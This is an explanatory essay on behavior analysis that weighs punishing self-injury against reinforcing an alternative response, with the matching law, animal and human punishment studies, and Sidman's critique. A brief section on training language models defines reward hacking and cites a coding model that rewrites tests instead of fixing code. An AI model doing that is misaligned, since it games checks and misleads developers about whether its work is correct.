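# Reinforcing Alternative Behavior Versus Punishing Unwanted Behavior

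## Reinforcement, punishment and extinction

Applied behavior analysis is a branch of psychology that changes people's behavior by changing what happens before and after it. Therapists use it most often with autistic people and people with intellectual disabilities, and some of the hardest cases involve behavior that injures the person or someone nearby. Suppose a boy hits his head whenever a teacher gives him a worksheet. The teacher takes the worksheet away, and he stops. When the teacher gives him the worksheet again the next day, he hits himself again.

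A therapist can try to reduce the hitting in two ways. One is to punish it, so that each time the boy hits himself, something unpleasant follows or he loses something he likes. The other is to give him a different way to get what the hitting gets him, such as a card he can hand over for a break, and to make sure the card works. Behavior analysts have argued since the 1960s about which to use and when to combine them.

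*Punishment of self injurious behavior issues of behavior analysis* describes a 13-year-old boy living in an institution who injured himself, screamed and was aggressive. He cared little about adult attention and a great deal about avoiding tasks. His therapists treated the self-injury with a slap on the thigh and reported that it was effective. However, a slap alone doesn't give a child another way to get out of a task.

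### Definitions by effect

A consequence is reinforcement if it makes the behavior it follows more likely, and punishment if it makes that behavior less likely, whether or not it hurts. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, a response to criticisms from autism rights activists, gives the example of a driver who parks across two spaces and hears a passerby call this inconsiderate. If the driver parks that way less often afterwards, the remark was punishment. *A Discussion of Positive Behavior Support and Applied Behavior Analysis* points out that even a kiss is punishment if it reduces the behavior it follows. A scolding that doesn't change a child's behavior is not punishment in this sense, however unpleasant it is.

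Because these terms are defined by their effects on behavior, "punishment reduces behavior" is true by definition. Experiments can show whether a particular slap, fine or reprimand acts as a punisher for a particular person, how large the effect is, and what other effects it has. The same applies to praise and sweets as reinforcers.

"Positive" means that a consequence adds something to the person's situation, and "negative" means that it takes something away. Either kind can reinforce or punish behavior, which gives four combinations.

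| | The behavior becomes more likely | The behavior becomes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| The consequence adds something | Positive reinforcement: the boy finishes a sum, the teacher praises him, and he does more sums | Positive punishment: he hits himself, a therapist slaps his thigh, and he hits himself less |
| The consequence removes something | Negative reinforcement: he hits himself, the teacher removes the worksheet, and he hits himself more | Negative punishment: he hits himself, the teacher takes his toy car for a while, and he hits himself less |

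Negative reinforcement strengthens behavior, which is the opposite of what punishment does, though people often confuse the two. The boy keeps hitting because it gets the worksheet taken away. The teacher's response is also negatively reinforced, since taking the worksheet away ends something that distresses her, and she will probably do it sooner next time. Treatment can use negative reinforcement too. If handing over the card also ends the work, the boy becomes more likely to hand it over.

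*Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare* traces part of the confusion about negative reinforcement to trainers who deliberately introduced something unpleasant so that an animal would act to escape it. Taking a painkiller that ends a headache is also negative reinforcement. *Working Dog Training for the Twenty-First Century* notes that researchers still dispute whether the positive/negative distinction is worth keeping. For example, WSU's *Module 6*, a university textbook chapter on operant conditioning (learning from consequences), treats a food pellet as something a rat earns and eating when hungry as an escape from hunger, so a meal seems to be both positive and negative reinforcement.

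Extinction means withholding the reinforcer that used to follow a behavior. For the boy, the worksheet stays on the desk when he hits himself. Ignoring him but letting him off the work would not be extinction, because hitting got him a break, not attention. So a therapist has to know the function of a behavior, meaning the reinforcer that keeps it going, before arranging extinction. Negative punishment takes away something the boy didn't get by hitting, such as the toy car, whereas extinction only withholds the break that hitting used to get him.

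Two reinforcement-based treatments are common in this field. Differential reinforcement of alternative behavior (DRA) means reinforcing a specified alternative response, usually while reinforcing the problem behavior (the one the treatment aims to reduce) less or not at all. The break card is an example of DRA. Differential reinforcement of other behavior (DRO) means giving a reinforcer when the problem behavior has not occurred for a set time, such as a short break after every five minutes without a hit.

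Delay weakens all of these procedures. According to WSU, if too much time passes between a response and its consequence, another behavior can occur in the meantime and be reinforced instead. Larger consequences also have larger effects.

### Schedules and the matching law

Few behaviors are reinforced every time they occur. A schedule is the rule that determines which responses are reinforced. A ratio schedule reinforces a response after a certain number of responses, such as every fifth one. An interval schedule reinforces the first response after a certain time, such as two minutes, and earlier responses produce nothing. In both kinds, the requirement can be fixed or can vary around an average. A teacher who gives in after about five hits has put the boy on a variable-ratio schedule. If she is busy with other children and free to respond to the next hit only every few minutes, the schedule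 is closer to variable-interval.

In *Sobre a lei do efeito* (2008), the Portuguese translation of a 1970 paper on the law of effect, the Harvard psychologist R. J. Herrnstein explains that doubling the response rate on a ratio schedule doubles the reinforcers. On an interval schedule, extra responding brings almost nothing once the animal responds often enough to collect each reinforcer soon after it comes due. Responding on a ratio schedule can therefore keep rising or keep falling, because more responding brings more reinforcement, which strengthens responding further, and less responding has the opposite effect. Herrnstein cites two pigeons that other experimenters moved from a variable-interval to a variable-ratio schedule with the same number of responses per reinforcer. One sped up and the other practically stopped.

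The boy with a break card has two responses available at once, and the simple matching law is an equation for how behavior divides in such cases:

B1/(B1+B2) = R1/(R1+R2)

B1 and B2 are the rates of the two responses, and R1 and R2 are the rates of reinforcement that the person or animal actually obtains from each. A response's share of the behavior equals its share of the reinforcement.

The first evidence came from three hungry pigeons in Herrnstein's *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response as a Function of Frequency* (1961). Each bird had two keys to peck, each with its own variable-interval schedule, and a successful peck gave it four seconds of access to grain. In one arrangement the average interval was 2.25 minutes on the first key and 4.5 minutes on the second, or about 26.7 and 13.3 reinforcers an hour, 40 in all. The first key supplied two thirds of the food, so the equation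 predicts that it will get two thirds of the pecks. Across all the arrangements, the birds' shares of pecks were within about 8% of the prediction.

The birds matched their share of pecks on each key to the share of food it gave them, with the help of a small penalty for switching. After changing keys, a bird could earn no food for 1.5 seconds. When Herrnstein removed the penalty, two birds that got about 66% of their food from one key made only 50% and 56% of their pecks on it. He thought that without the penalty, food sometimes reinforced the switching itself, which made the birds divide their pecks more evenly.

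The equation could have turned out to be false. Herrnstein pointed out in 1970 that the birds pecked about 100 times per reinforcer, so they could have divided their pecks between the keys in almost any proportion. If every peck had produced food, each key's share of the pecks would have matched its share of the food automatically.

*Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands* reports that researchers consistently find this form of matching only when both schedules are variable-interval or equivalent. On those schedules, a reinforcer stays available from when it comes due until the animal collects it, so an occasional visit to the poorer side makes sense. On two unequal ratio schedules, each side yields reinforcers in proportion to the responses made there, but the proportion differs between the sides. The two fractions in the equation can then be equal only if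 the animal makes all its responses on one side.

For treatment, how often the boy hits himself matters more than what share of his responses are hits. The equation would still hold if he hit himself as much as ever and also used the card a great deal. Herrnstein's 1961 explanation would have allowed this, because he proposed that the pigeons' rate of pecking on each key depended only on the food from that key. His experiment could not test this against the rival idea that the keys compete, because he had held the total at 40 reinforcers an hour. He did mention pigeons in another laboratory whose pecking on an unchanged schedule shifted when the experimenter changed the other schedule.

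By 1970 Herrnstein had a different equation, in which the absolute rate of a response is proportional to its share of the reinforcement. Suppose hitting and the card earn equally many breaks, and the teacher then triples the number the card earns and changes nothing else. Hitting's share of the reinforcement drops from a half to a quarter, so the amount of hitting should fall by half without any punishment. This is the theoretical case for reinforcing an alternative, and it depends on the 1970 equation being correct.

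Borrero and Vollmer (2002), in *An application of the matching law to severe problem behavior*, recorded four people with developmental disabilities interacting with their caregivers. In all four, problem behavior's share of responding approximately matched its share of reinforcement, as the matching law predicts. This result is weaker than it sounds because the caregivers responded as they liked. If a caregiver happens to reinforce the same fraction of hits as of polite requests, the shares match automatically. Borrero, Vollmer and colleagues (2010), in *Concurrent Reinforcement Schedules for Problem Behavior and Appropriate Behavior*, dealt with this by setting the reinforcer rates themselves, on variable-interval schedules, and found roughly the same relation in children. They also discussed how hard it is to get steady responding in a clinic and to decide what counts as a reinforced response.

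### Evidence about one person

The samples of three pigeons and four people are small, but behavior analysts defend them by pointing to single-case designs, in which each subject serves as its own comparison.

In a reversal design, the researcher measures the behavior without treatment, introduces the treatment, withdraws it, and introduces it again. If the boy's hitting falls, rises and falls in step with these changes, a new medicine or a change of classroom is a poor explanation, because it would have had to come and go on the same days. Herrnstein's pigeons went through a similar sequence. Pigeon 231, for example, spent 35 sessions with the right-hand key set to provide food five times as often as the left, 37 with the right-hand key providing none, 17 with the original rates restored, and 40 with those rates swapped between the keys.

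A multielement design alternates conditions quickly, often with several sessions in a day. For example, ten minutes of schoolwork might be followed by ten of play and then ten more of schoolwork, with the order mixed. If the hitting is frequent in nearly every work session and rare in the others, the work is very likely responsible. This design takes less time than a reversal, but one session can affect behavior in the next.

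A reversal can be hard to carry out because someone has to agree to let the hitting return, and a child who has learned to ask for a break may keep asking after the treatment is withdrawn. In such cases researchers often use a multiple-baseline design, where they start the treatment at different times for different behaviors or settings and check whether each one changes only when its treatment starts.

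Any of these designs can support a causal claim about this boy under these conditions, but none provides an estimate of how many other children would respond the same way. The participants are not a random sample, and they have often been referred to a specialist clinic. Researchers also have more reason to write up a treatment that succeeded than one that failed. Repeating the experiment with more people helps, but even with ten published successes, there could be any number of unpublished failures. A case series that includes every consecutive patient reduces that problem, although its patients still come from one sort of clinic.

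### What it means for a treatment to work

Baer, Wolf and Risley (1968), in *Some current dimensions of applied behavior analysis*, set standards that the field still uses. They wanted changes large enough to matter, and they wanted researchers to check whether the changes lasted and whether they reached other situations and other behaviors. For comparing a cost with an alternative, it is worth keeping these questions apart:

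- How fast does the problem behavior fall? This matters a great deal if every hit could damage an eye.
- How completely does it fall? An 80% reduction from 100 hits an hour leaves 20.
- Does the reduction last once the therapist has gone?
- Does it transfer to home, to other teachers, to the school bus?
- What side effects come with it, such as fear, aggression or avoidance of the person who delivers the treatment?
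- Does the person gain a skill that he can use?

A treatment can do well in one respect and badly in another. A slap might stop a child from hitting within a day, but only when the adult who gave it is in the room. Another child might learn to use a break card in a week, then go back to hitting the first time a substitute teacher ignores the card. So a claim that one treatment "works better" means little unless somebody says in which respect.

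Behavior analysts use the term "social validity" for the separate question of whether the people concerned find the goals, methods and results acceptable. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* largely defends the field but concedes that published studies do not commonly include autistic people in choosing the goals.

### Reinforcement learning for language models

Engineers also use the word "reinforcement" for a way of training language models, the programs behind chatbots. The model generates several answers to a prompt, and a person, a second model or an automatic test scores each one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. Reinforcement and punishment are defined by their effects on behavior, so the terms apply here without any claim that the model enjoys or dislikes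 anything. The distinction between a penalty and a missing reward is less clear, because many of these algorithms compare each score with the average for the same prompt, and an answer that merely scores below average also becomes less likely. This training strengthens whatever behavior scores well, which may differ from what the developers wanted. Reward hacking is earning a high training or test score in a way the developers did not intend, as when a coding model rewrites the tests instead of fixing the program.

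## When punishment suppresses behavior and what an alternative adds

A teacher can't be sure in advance that a reprimand will act as a punisher. In 1966, the psychologists Nathan Azrin and William Holz, who had run many of the key experiments, reviewed the conditions that make punishment effective. They concluded that a punisher suppresses a response best when it is intense, follows the response immediately and every time, and starts at full strength instead of building up. It also works better when the subject has little motivation to make the response and can get the same reinforcer in another way that isn't punished.

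Because of that last condition, the two treatments for the boy who hits himself over worksheets could work together. Having a break card might make a mild punisher effective.

### Strength, timing and motivation

Changing only a punisher's intensity can produce anything from no suppression to total suppression. Solomon (1964) described this range for responses learned for a reward. The weakest punishers only rouse the animal or serve as a signal. Stronger ones suppress the response temporarily, with full or partial recovery, and the strongest stop it permanently. Church (1963) added that each situation has a measurable threshold that a punisher must exceed to have an effect.

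Starting with the mildest punisher available and raising it if it fails seems to be a bad approach, though a caregiver who wants to be kind will probably take it. In an experiment by Fontes and colleagues (2022), animals could press a punished lever or a safe one. According to Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarizes research for practitioners, animals given a steady, moderate shock soon switched to the safe lever, while those whose shock rose slowly kept pressing the punished lever for longer. The same difference appeared when the animals returned after a break. So a gradual increase can expose the subject to more punishment overall and still suppress the behavior less.

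A response is easier to connect with its consequence when the consequence is immediate and frequent. When a mother tells a child to wait until his father gets home, the punishment follows whatever the child is doing when his father arrives. Frequency mattered in experiments where pigeons could peck two keys that both produced food on variable-interval schedules. Pecks on one key also produced timeouts, periods when neither key produced food. The fewer pecks it took to produce a timeout, the smaller that key's share of the pecks became. Its share of the food stayed the same, so changes in food don't explain the shift.

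A punisher can suppress behavior without following every response. In *Instrumental aversion coding in the basolateral amygdala*, a study of how rats' brains handle punishment, every tenth press on one lever brought a mild footshock. The rats soon pressed that lever much less than a safe one, although their pressing on it rose again slightly over the six punishment sessions.

The motivation condition concerns the reward for the response. Behaviorist Book Club describes rats that could get food by pressing one lever ten times or another lever twenty times. They preferred the ten-press lever until the experimenters added shock to it. The rats then switched to the other lever, and did so faster when the shock was stronger. Hunger and a calming drug also changed how quickly they switched.

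How much punishment suppresses behavior also depends on the kind of reward. Pelloux, Murray and Everitt (2014), in *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, trained some rats to work for sugar solution and others for cocaine, then gave both the same footshocks. The shocks suppressed working for sugar much more than working for cocaine. The comparison is imperfect because the cocaine rats also had to wait ten minutes after each infusion, while the sugar rats waited twenty seconds.

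The effect of punishment also depends on the schedule of reinforcement. On an interval schedule, as Herrnstein explained, an animal can respond much less and still collect most of its reinforcers. *Random interval schedule of reinforcement influences punishment resistance for cocaine in rats* found that punished rats on an interval schedule reduced their pressing more than their intake, whereas on a ratio schedule the two fell together. If the boy's teacher is usually too busy to respond to a hit more than once every few minutes, a punisher might halve the boy's hitting but leave him with nearly as many breaks. Each remaining hit would then be more likely to get him a break, which a count of hits alone would not show.

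### Whether the suppression lasts

In 1963 Holz and Azrin compared punishment with several other ways of eliminating a response, including extinction, satiation (giving an animal so much food that it stops working for it) and stimulus change (altering the surroundings in which it responds). Punishment worked best. Extinction takes time, satiation wears off when the animal gets hungry again, and a change in the surroundings loses its effect once it is no longer new. However, the comparison didn't include reinforcing a different response, so it has little bearing on the choice between punishing a behavior and teaching someone to use a break card.

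The result challenged an older belief that punishment has only temporary effects. That belief owed a lot to a 1944 experiment by the psychologist W. K. Estes, who stopped giving rats food for responding (extinction) and shocked some of them when they responded. The shocks made responding fall faster, but it rose again once they stopped. Azrin and Holz suggested that, because the shocks came only when food no longer did, they might have become a signal that responding was useless, and removing that signal would bring responding back. Holz and Azrin had already shown in 1961 that a shock can act as a signal for food if it comes only when food is available.

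*Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment* (Shahan, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) tested this reading with three groups of rats. Two groups first earned food and received shocks for the same response, while the third earned food without shocks. The experimenters then stopped the food for all three groups and switched the shocks on and off in different orders. If shock works as a signal for "no food", it should do so mainly in the third group, whose first shocks came just after the food ended. They found some evidence of a signal in that group, but all the other changes looked like the effects of something unpleasant starting or stopping.

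Estes was right that suppression often ends when the punisher is withdrawn. Shahan and colleagues accept this but reject the usual conclusion that punishment is a weaker or less direct process than reinforcement. They argue that this conclusion assumes reinforcement directly strengthens a response, which they think is false. In any case, reinforcement also loses its effect when someone withdraws it. A break card, for example, will stop working if teachers stop honoring it.

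### Experiments with an alternative response

Holz, Azrin and Ayllon worked with psychiatric patients, who earned reinforcers by making a simple response. That response could bring on a mild punisher, a short period in which responding earned nothing. The punisher suppressed the response more when the patients could also earn reinforcers with a second, unpunished response.

This might have been specific to that punisher. How much is lost during a period without reinforcement depends on what else is available, so adding a second response could change the punisher as well as the choice. *Punishment by noise in an alternative response situation* (Herman and Azrin, 1964) is a useful comparison because its punisher stayed the same whether or not another response was available. Human subjects responded on a variable-interval schedule, and every response produced a brief noise. The noise suppressed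 responding more when an unpunished response was available.

Researchers didn't test this in a clinical setting until much later. Thompson, Iwata and colleagues examined whether reinforcing an alternative would let therapists use less intrusive punishers in *Effects of reinforcement for alternative behavior during punishment of self-injury* (1999). According to Behaviorist Book Club, the study involved four adults with intellectual disabilities who hit or bit themselves. Therapists responded to each instance with a brief reprimand or light manual restraint. In some conditions, they also gave the adults leisure items and praised them for touching or handling the items. The mild punishers worked better when combined with this reinforcement.

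Reinforcing an alternative should draw some behavior away from the original response even without punishment, as the matching law predicts. So if a researcher finds less hitting with a punisher and leisure items than with the punisher alone, the leisure items may have caused the extra reduction by themselves. To show that the alternative makes the punisher work better, the researcher has to measure how much further the punisher reduces hitting when the alternative is already available.

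Pelloux and colleagues come closer to this because some of their rats could get sugar solution by poking their noses into a recess, starting about a week before the shocks began. The rats pressed one lever ("seeking") to gain access to a second, which they pressed for cocaine ("taking"). During punishment, half of the cycles ended in a shock instead of cocaine, either for seeking or for taking, and the rest went on as before. Without sugar, shocks for taking suppressed the rats' behavior less than shocks for seeking. With sugar available, that difference disappeared, and the rats poked for sugar more than they had before the shocks, especially if the shocks were for taking.

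Pelloux and colleagues then gave other rats further daily access to cocaine, for either one hour or six, before punishing seeking. Sugar again helped the shocks suppress seeking after extensive cocaine use, though some rats kept seeking cocaine despite both the shocks and the sugar. An alternative can evidently help even when it supplies a different reinforcer from the punished response, as sugar did here. But these rats might have given up cocaine-seeking more readily if the alternative had been a safe way to get cocaine.

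### Subtraction and competition

One old theory of why alternatives matter to punishment is that punishment works by producing them. On this account, a shock makes the animal do something else, such as freeze or move away, and that behavior displaces the punished response. Dunham (1971) pointed out that, for the theory to be true, another behavior must develop during punishment and must be what reduces the punished response. He found no direct evidence for either, despite a decade of active research on punishment.

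Some later evidence supports the first explanation. In the amygdala study, the rats pressed the safe lever more and more as punishment went on. This can't have crowded out pressing on the punished lever, because the levers were available one at a time, in alternating five-minute periods. The rats may still have been doing something else during the punished periods.

Two equations make the dispute more precise. Both start from the simple matching law, in which a response's share of behavior equals its share of reinforcement. The direct-suppression theory treats a punisher as cancelling some of the reinforcement for the response it follows. If P1 and P2 are the rates of punishment for the two responses, and c is the amount of reinforcement that one punisher is worth, then

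B1/(B1+B2) = (R1 − cP1) / [(R1 − cP1) + (R2 − cP2)]

In the competitive-suppression theory, a punisher for one response leaves that response's own reinforcement alone and adds to the value of the other:

B1/(B1+B2) = (R1 + cP2) / [(R1 + cP2) + (R2 + cP1)]

If an experimenter punishes only one response, both equations predict a move toward the other, so the direction of the change can't show which equation is right. Punishing both responses equally is a better test. Suppose the first response earns 60 reinforcers an hour and the second earns 20, with 10 punishers an hour for each and c equal to 1. Without punishment, the first response should get 60/80 of the behavior, or 0.75. Direct suppression leaves 50 and 10, so the first response's share should rise to 50/60, or 0.83. Competitive suppression gives 70 and 30, so that share should fall to 0.70.

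| Arrangement | Share of the richer response without punishment | Direct suppression predicts | Competitive suppression predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 20 reinforcers, 10 punishers for the richer response only | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 60 and 20 reinforcers, 10 punishers for each response | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 120 and 40 reinforcers, 10 punishers for each response | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

The figure is 0.83 because the same loss is a larger share of what the poorer response earns. Ten punishers take away half of what that response earns, but only a sixth of what the richer one earns.

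de Villiers (1980), in *Toward a quantitative theory of punishment*, ran this test on six pigeons. Two keys paid food at different rates, and pecks on both brought shocks at equal rates. At several shock intensities, all six birds gave the richer key a larger share of their pecks and their time than its share of the food. This is what subtraction predicts and the opposite of what competition predicts. Experimenters have also tried something like the last row of the table, raising the food on both keys by the same factor while leaving the punishment alone. The pigeons' preference for the richer key became weaker, as it should if a fixed loss matters less to a bird with more to lose.

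The best-known comparison in people is *Punishment in human choice* (Critchfield, Paletz and colleagues, 2003). College students clicked a mouse on two options that paid money on variable-interval schedules, and they also lost money on such schedules. According to Behaviorist Book Club, direct suppression fitted the choices better for six of seven students, and in 11 of 13 further cases. Other work with monetary gains and losses suggests that c is larger than 1 for people, since a single loss took away more value than a single gain added.

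The exception comes from a signal-detection task in Lie and Alsop (2007), *Reinforcement and punishment in behavioral models of signal detection*. Students judged whether arrays of a hundred objects contained more blue or yellow ones, with reinforcement for correct answers and punishment for errors. The preliminary results fitted the competitive theory better. Lie and Alsop agree that studies of free choice favor subtraction, though they counted only two published animal studies that had compared the theories directly. One possible reason for the different result is that a loss for answering "blue" also shows the student that the answer was "yellow", while a loss for clicking one of two buttons that both produce reinforcers gives no such information. If so, the result may have more to do with this information than with how punishers combine with reinforcers.

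Lie and Alsop also note a mathematical problem with subtraction. Their version of the equation is undefined once a response's punishment is worth as much as its reinforcement. This matters in practice because animals and people sometimes persist in behavior whose punishment seems to outweigh its reinforcement.

It's also possible that neither equation is right. Klapes (2020), in *Predicting and Testing a Contemporary Quantitative Model of Punishment*, tested five new models of punishment on earlier researchers' data, and none had more support than the generalized matching law, which leaves punishment out. He suspected that there were too few data points to fit each model. Behaviorist Book Club's *A contemporary quantitative model for continuous choice under reinforcing and punishing contingencies* reports that, in a later paper by Klapes and colleagues, a "concatenated" matching law fitted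 human data far better than the older additive and subtractive models. Such a law usually multiplies a ratio of reinforcers by a ratio of punishers, so equal punishment cancels out. It therefore doesn't obviously explain why de Villiers's pigeons moved toward the richer key.

For now, the subtraction account seems more likely to be right for simple choices between two reinforced responses, and it has a useful consequence for treatment. In Herrnstein's 1970 equation, the rate of a response is proportional to its share of all the reinforcement available. Suppose the boy's hitting gets him 60 breaks an hour and everything else in the room provides reinforcement equivalent to another 20. Hitting should occur at 60/80, or 75%, of its maximum rate. A punisher that cancels the effect of 10 of the 60 breaks lowers this to 50/70, or 71%, a relative reduction of about 5%.

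If he also has a card that earns 60 breaks an hour, hitting falls to 60/140, or 43%, before anyone punishes it. Adding the same punisher lowers it to 50/130, or 38%, a proportional reduction of about 10%. That is about twice the proportional reduction without the card, which agrees with the direction of Herman and Azrin's result. But most of the drop from 75% to 38% comes from the card.

### People who do not learn what is punished

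These equations use the punishers that a person actually receives. They leave out whether the person has worked out what brought them on.

Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues studied this with an online game, "Planets and Pirates", in *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* (2021). Psychology students clicked on two planets, and each click had a 50% chance of earning 100 points. After six minutes, each click on one planet also had a 20% chance of summoning a pirate ship, which appeared 1.5 seconds later and then took a fifth of the player's points. Clicks on the other planet summoned a different, harmless ship just as often. During half of the ships' visits, players could spend 50 points on a shield.

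By most of Azrin and Holz's conditions, the punishment should have worked well. The loss was large and introduced at full strength, and the safe planet was always on the screen and just as rewarding. Yet only 43 of the 135 players came to strongly prefer the safe planet. The other 92 kept clicking on both about equally and, on average, gained no significant number of points once the attacks began.

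The 92 insensitive players knew which ship was dangerous, as the others did, but they hadn't learned which planet summoned which ship, and they had it backwards more often. They rated losing points as badly as the others did, clicked about as much overall, and if anything liked the rewards slightly less. The groups didn't differ on questionnaires about anxiety, impulsivity and other traits. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues could put 84.7% of the players in the right group from their beliefs about which planet caused attacks, compared with 68% if they had guessed "insensitive" for everyone.

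This explanation is open to some doubt. The experimenters excluded 110 of the 245 recruited students because those students answered questions too quickly or slowly, or failed attention checks. The link between beliefs and clicking is also a correlation, and causation could partly run the other way, since someone who switches rapidly between planets will have trouble telling which click brought a ship 1.5 seconds later. And the 92 used the shield about as often against the harmless ship as against the dangerous one, even though they could tell the experimenters which was which, so ignorance can't fully explain their behavior.

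But *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, the 2019 rat study on which the game was based, found the same split between sensitive and insensitive animals and traced it to the same failure of learning. The first sessions may be especially important. *Disinhibition of ventral tegmental area during initial punishment learning* found that interfering with a midbrain region while rats were first learning about a punisher left them insensitive to it long afterwards.

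The loss bothered the 92 players, but the direct-suppression equation would need a value of c close to zero for them, which one would normally take to mean that it didn't. A therapist who assumed that a failing punisher didn't bother someone might make it stronger, when the person already dislikes it and doesn't know how to avoid it. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues suggest that the delay and the uncertain connection between click and ship were partly why the punishment failed in the game, and point out that punishment in ordinary life usually has both. They didn't vary either, so the game can't show how much a quicker or more reliable punisher would have helped.

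An unpunished alternative didn't help these players because they didn't know it was the safe one. A break card is easier to learn about in one respect, because the therapist can make sure it works immediately and every time. The experiment leaves open whether people who fail to learn what is punished also have trouble learning what is rewarded.

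## Escape, avoidance and other side effects

Murray Sidman, a behavior analyst who studied avoidance and punishment in the laboratory and also worked with autistic people, agreed that punishment can stop a behavior. In his 1989 book *Coercion and Its Fallout*, he argued that it still costs more than it gains. Sidman (1993), in *Reflections on Behavior Analysis and Coercion*, adapted the book into an essay for other behavior analysts. His argument comes down to five premises:

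1. Punishment only stops behavior. Unless it is extremely strong, the effect is temporary, and it doesn't teach the person another way to get what the old behavior got.
2. People and places that signal punishment become punishers themselves.
3. The person therefore tries to escape or avoid them. If he can't, he eventually attacks or resists, which Sidman calls countercontrol.
4. When punishment seems to work, the therapist becomes more likely to use it again.
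5. Positive reinforcement and good teaching can nearly always do the job instead.

Sidman concluded that punishment should not be a standard method of treatment. He allowed exceptions for emergencies, such as holding a strong teenager still until a life-threatening attack passes, but he didn't want rare cases to determine the rules for other cases. When therapists claimed to have tried everything, he offered to suggest a procedure they had not tried, and he expected to be able to do so most of the time.

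Much depends on Sidman's claim about reinforcement, because a treatment that made a child afraid of his therapist could still be worth it if nothing else would stop him from blinding himself. Sidman's essay supports its separate claims about side effects mostly with everyday examples. One is the Code of Hammurabi, which he describes as prescribing that a physician whose patient lost an eye should lose one too. He is sure that many very ill patients went untreated because physicians were afraid to try. That's plausible, but he offers no record of it happening.

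### How escape and avoidance develop

Suppose a therapist slaps a boy's thigh whenever he hits himself. The slaps may make him hit himself less. But the therapist, her voice and the room where she works are present when he is slapped, so they can become unpleasant in themselves through Pavlovian conditioning, in which one event comes to signal another.

A boy whose therapist slaps him might run into the corridor to get away from her. The relief makes him more likely to run next time. This is escape, a response that ends something unpleasant. If he later refuses to enter her room, that is avoidance, a response that prevents something unpleasant from starting. Negative reinforcement strengthens both. Avoidance can continue after the therapist stops slapping him, because if he never enters the room, he can't find out that she has stopped.

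How strongly a boy comes to avoid a therapist who slaps him should depend on what else she does. If she spends six hours a day with him, gives him snacks and breaks, and slaps him twice, her arrival is a much better signal for a snack than for a slap. If she comes in only to punish him, her arrival reliably signals punishment. Sidman wrote that "Anyone who uses shock becomes a shock", which fits the second therapist much better than the first.

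Signals for unpleasant events can affect behavior that nobody punishes. The review *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* explains that such a signal can reduce responding for rewards even when it still earns the same rewards. So a boy who is afraid of his therapist might also do fewer sums and hand over his break card less often.

A person can also learn that a signal predicts the punisher without learning what causes it, as most players of the "Planets and Pirates" game did. If the boy did the same, he might learn to fear the therapist but keep hitting himself.

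Azrin, Hake and colleagues (1965), in *Motivational Aspects of Escape from Punishment*, measured suppression and escape at the same time. An animal could respond for food in a situation where its responses were also punished, or make a different response to move to a situation where they weren't. As the punisher became stronger, the animals made fewer punished responses and more escape responses on all three food schedules tested.

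The animals began to escape even when escaping meant getting less food. They kept escaping when the experimenters put escape on a schedule, so that it took a certain number of responses or worked only after a certain time. They also escaped from punishers that, when escape was impossible, suppressed the punished response only mildly.

That last result is the most worrying for treatment. With the door closed, the boy might hit himself nearly as often as before, and the therapist might conclude that the slap is too mild to bother him. He might leave if she opened the door, but a record of only his hits would not show that.

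However, these animals could escape to a place where the same response went unpunished, so they resemble a child who prefers a teacher who doesn't slap. The experiment measured escape while punishment was still in force, so it isn't evidence that punishment creates a lasting aversion to the person who delivers it.

### Testing Sidman's premises

Fontes and Shahan (2021), in *Punishment and its putative fallout*, reexamined the data on five of Sidman's concerns: temporary suppression, conditioned punishment (in which a signal for a punisher acts as a punisher), escape and avoidance, aggression, and countercontrol. They thought the concerns were reasonable but found little strong evidence that these problems are inevitable, long-lasting or specific to punishment.

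The belief that punishment suppresses behavior only temporarily goes back partly to the psychologist B. F. Skinner. *The Positive Side Effects of Reinforcement* (Epstein, 1985) recounts how Skinner used a mild punisher to suppress lever pressing in rats and then withdrew it. The rats then pressed so much that their total eventually came to about what it would have been without punishment. The strongest punishers can stop a response permanently, but Sidman made an exception for those, so the evidence supports his premise roughly as he stated it.

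If a therapist can't phase out a punisher without the behavior returning, the person stays exposed to whatever side effects it has. Lerman and Vorndran (2002) reviewed laboratory and clinical research in *On the status of knowledge for using punishment* and concluded that behavior analysts needed to understand punishment better before they could use it systematically and effectively. In particular, the field needed ways to make less intrusive punishers more effective and to phase out treatment successfully.

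Conditioned punishment is easier to demonstrate, because experimenters can present a signal for shock and measure its effect on other behavior. The signal usually loses its effect once nothing unpleasant follows it, provided the person still encounters it. The boy may therefore become less afraid of a therapist who stops slapping him but remains in his life, though he may stay afraid if he manages to avoid the therapist.

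Azrin and colleagues measured escape directly, but many other researchers only assumed it. Church complained in 1963 that very few experimenters had checked whether animals would learn to escape the punisher they used. Some could not have checked. One experimenter punished pigeons with shocks lasting less than a tenth of a second, and Church doubted that a pigeon could learn to escape something so brief.

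The word "avoidance" is also ambiguous, because psychologists often use it for the suppression of the punished behavior itself. When a rat that has received shocks in an alley stays in the start box, Solomon calls this passive avoidance, no matter what else the rat does there. Horner (2002), in a commentary on Lerman and Vorndran's review, defined aversive stimuli by their ability to produce avoidance, which then reduces the response. On that definition, every effective punisher produces avoidance. But a boy punished for hitting himself might avoid only the hitting, so researchers have to measure separately whether he also avoids his therapist.

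Animals also escape from situations in which nobody punishes them. *Avian Emotions*, a review of research on fear and frustration in birds, describes pigeons that could peck a key to turn off all the lights in their box. They pecked it more during periods with less food or none, although pecking didn't affect how much food they got. Balsam and Bondy (1983), in *The negative side effects of reward*, argued that reward should have side effects parallel to those of punishment because the two work similarly in basic experiments. Their argument is an inference, but the pigeon results support part of it.

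The evidence on aggression comes mostly from experiments that weren't about punishment in the strict sense. In the early 1960s, experimenters found that two rats in a chamber would often fight when shocked. But the shocks came regardless of what the rats did, so the rats couldn't prevent them by giving up a particular response. According to the review of Pavlovian conditioning, signals for unpleasant events can also increase attacks. It is therefore reasonable to watch for aggression after a slap, but a therapist can't use this evidence to predict how often it will occur when the slap follows only one behavior, which the boy can stop.

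Countercontrol, in which the punished person resists, has the weakest support in Sidman's essay. His main example is that the public was trying to restrict aversive therapy by law. This is poor evidence because voters can object to shocking children without ever having been shocked themselves.

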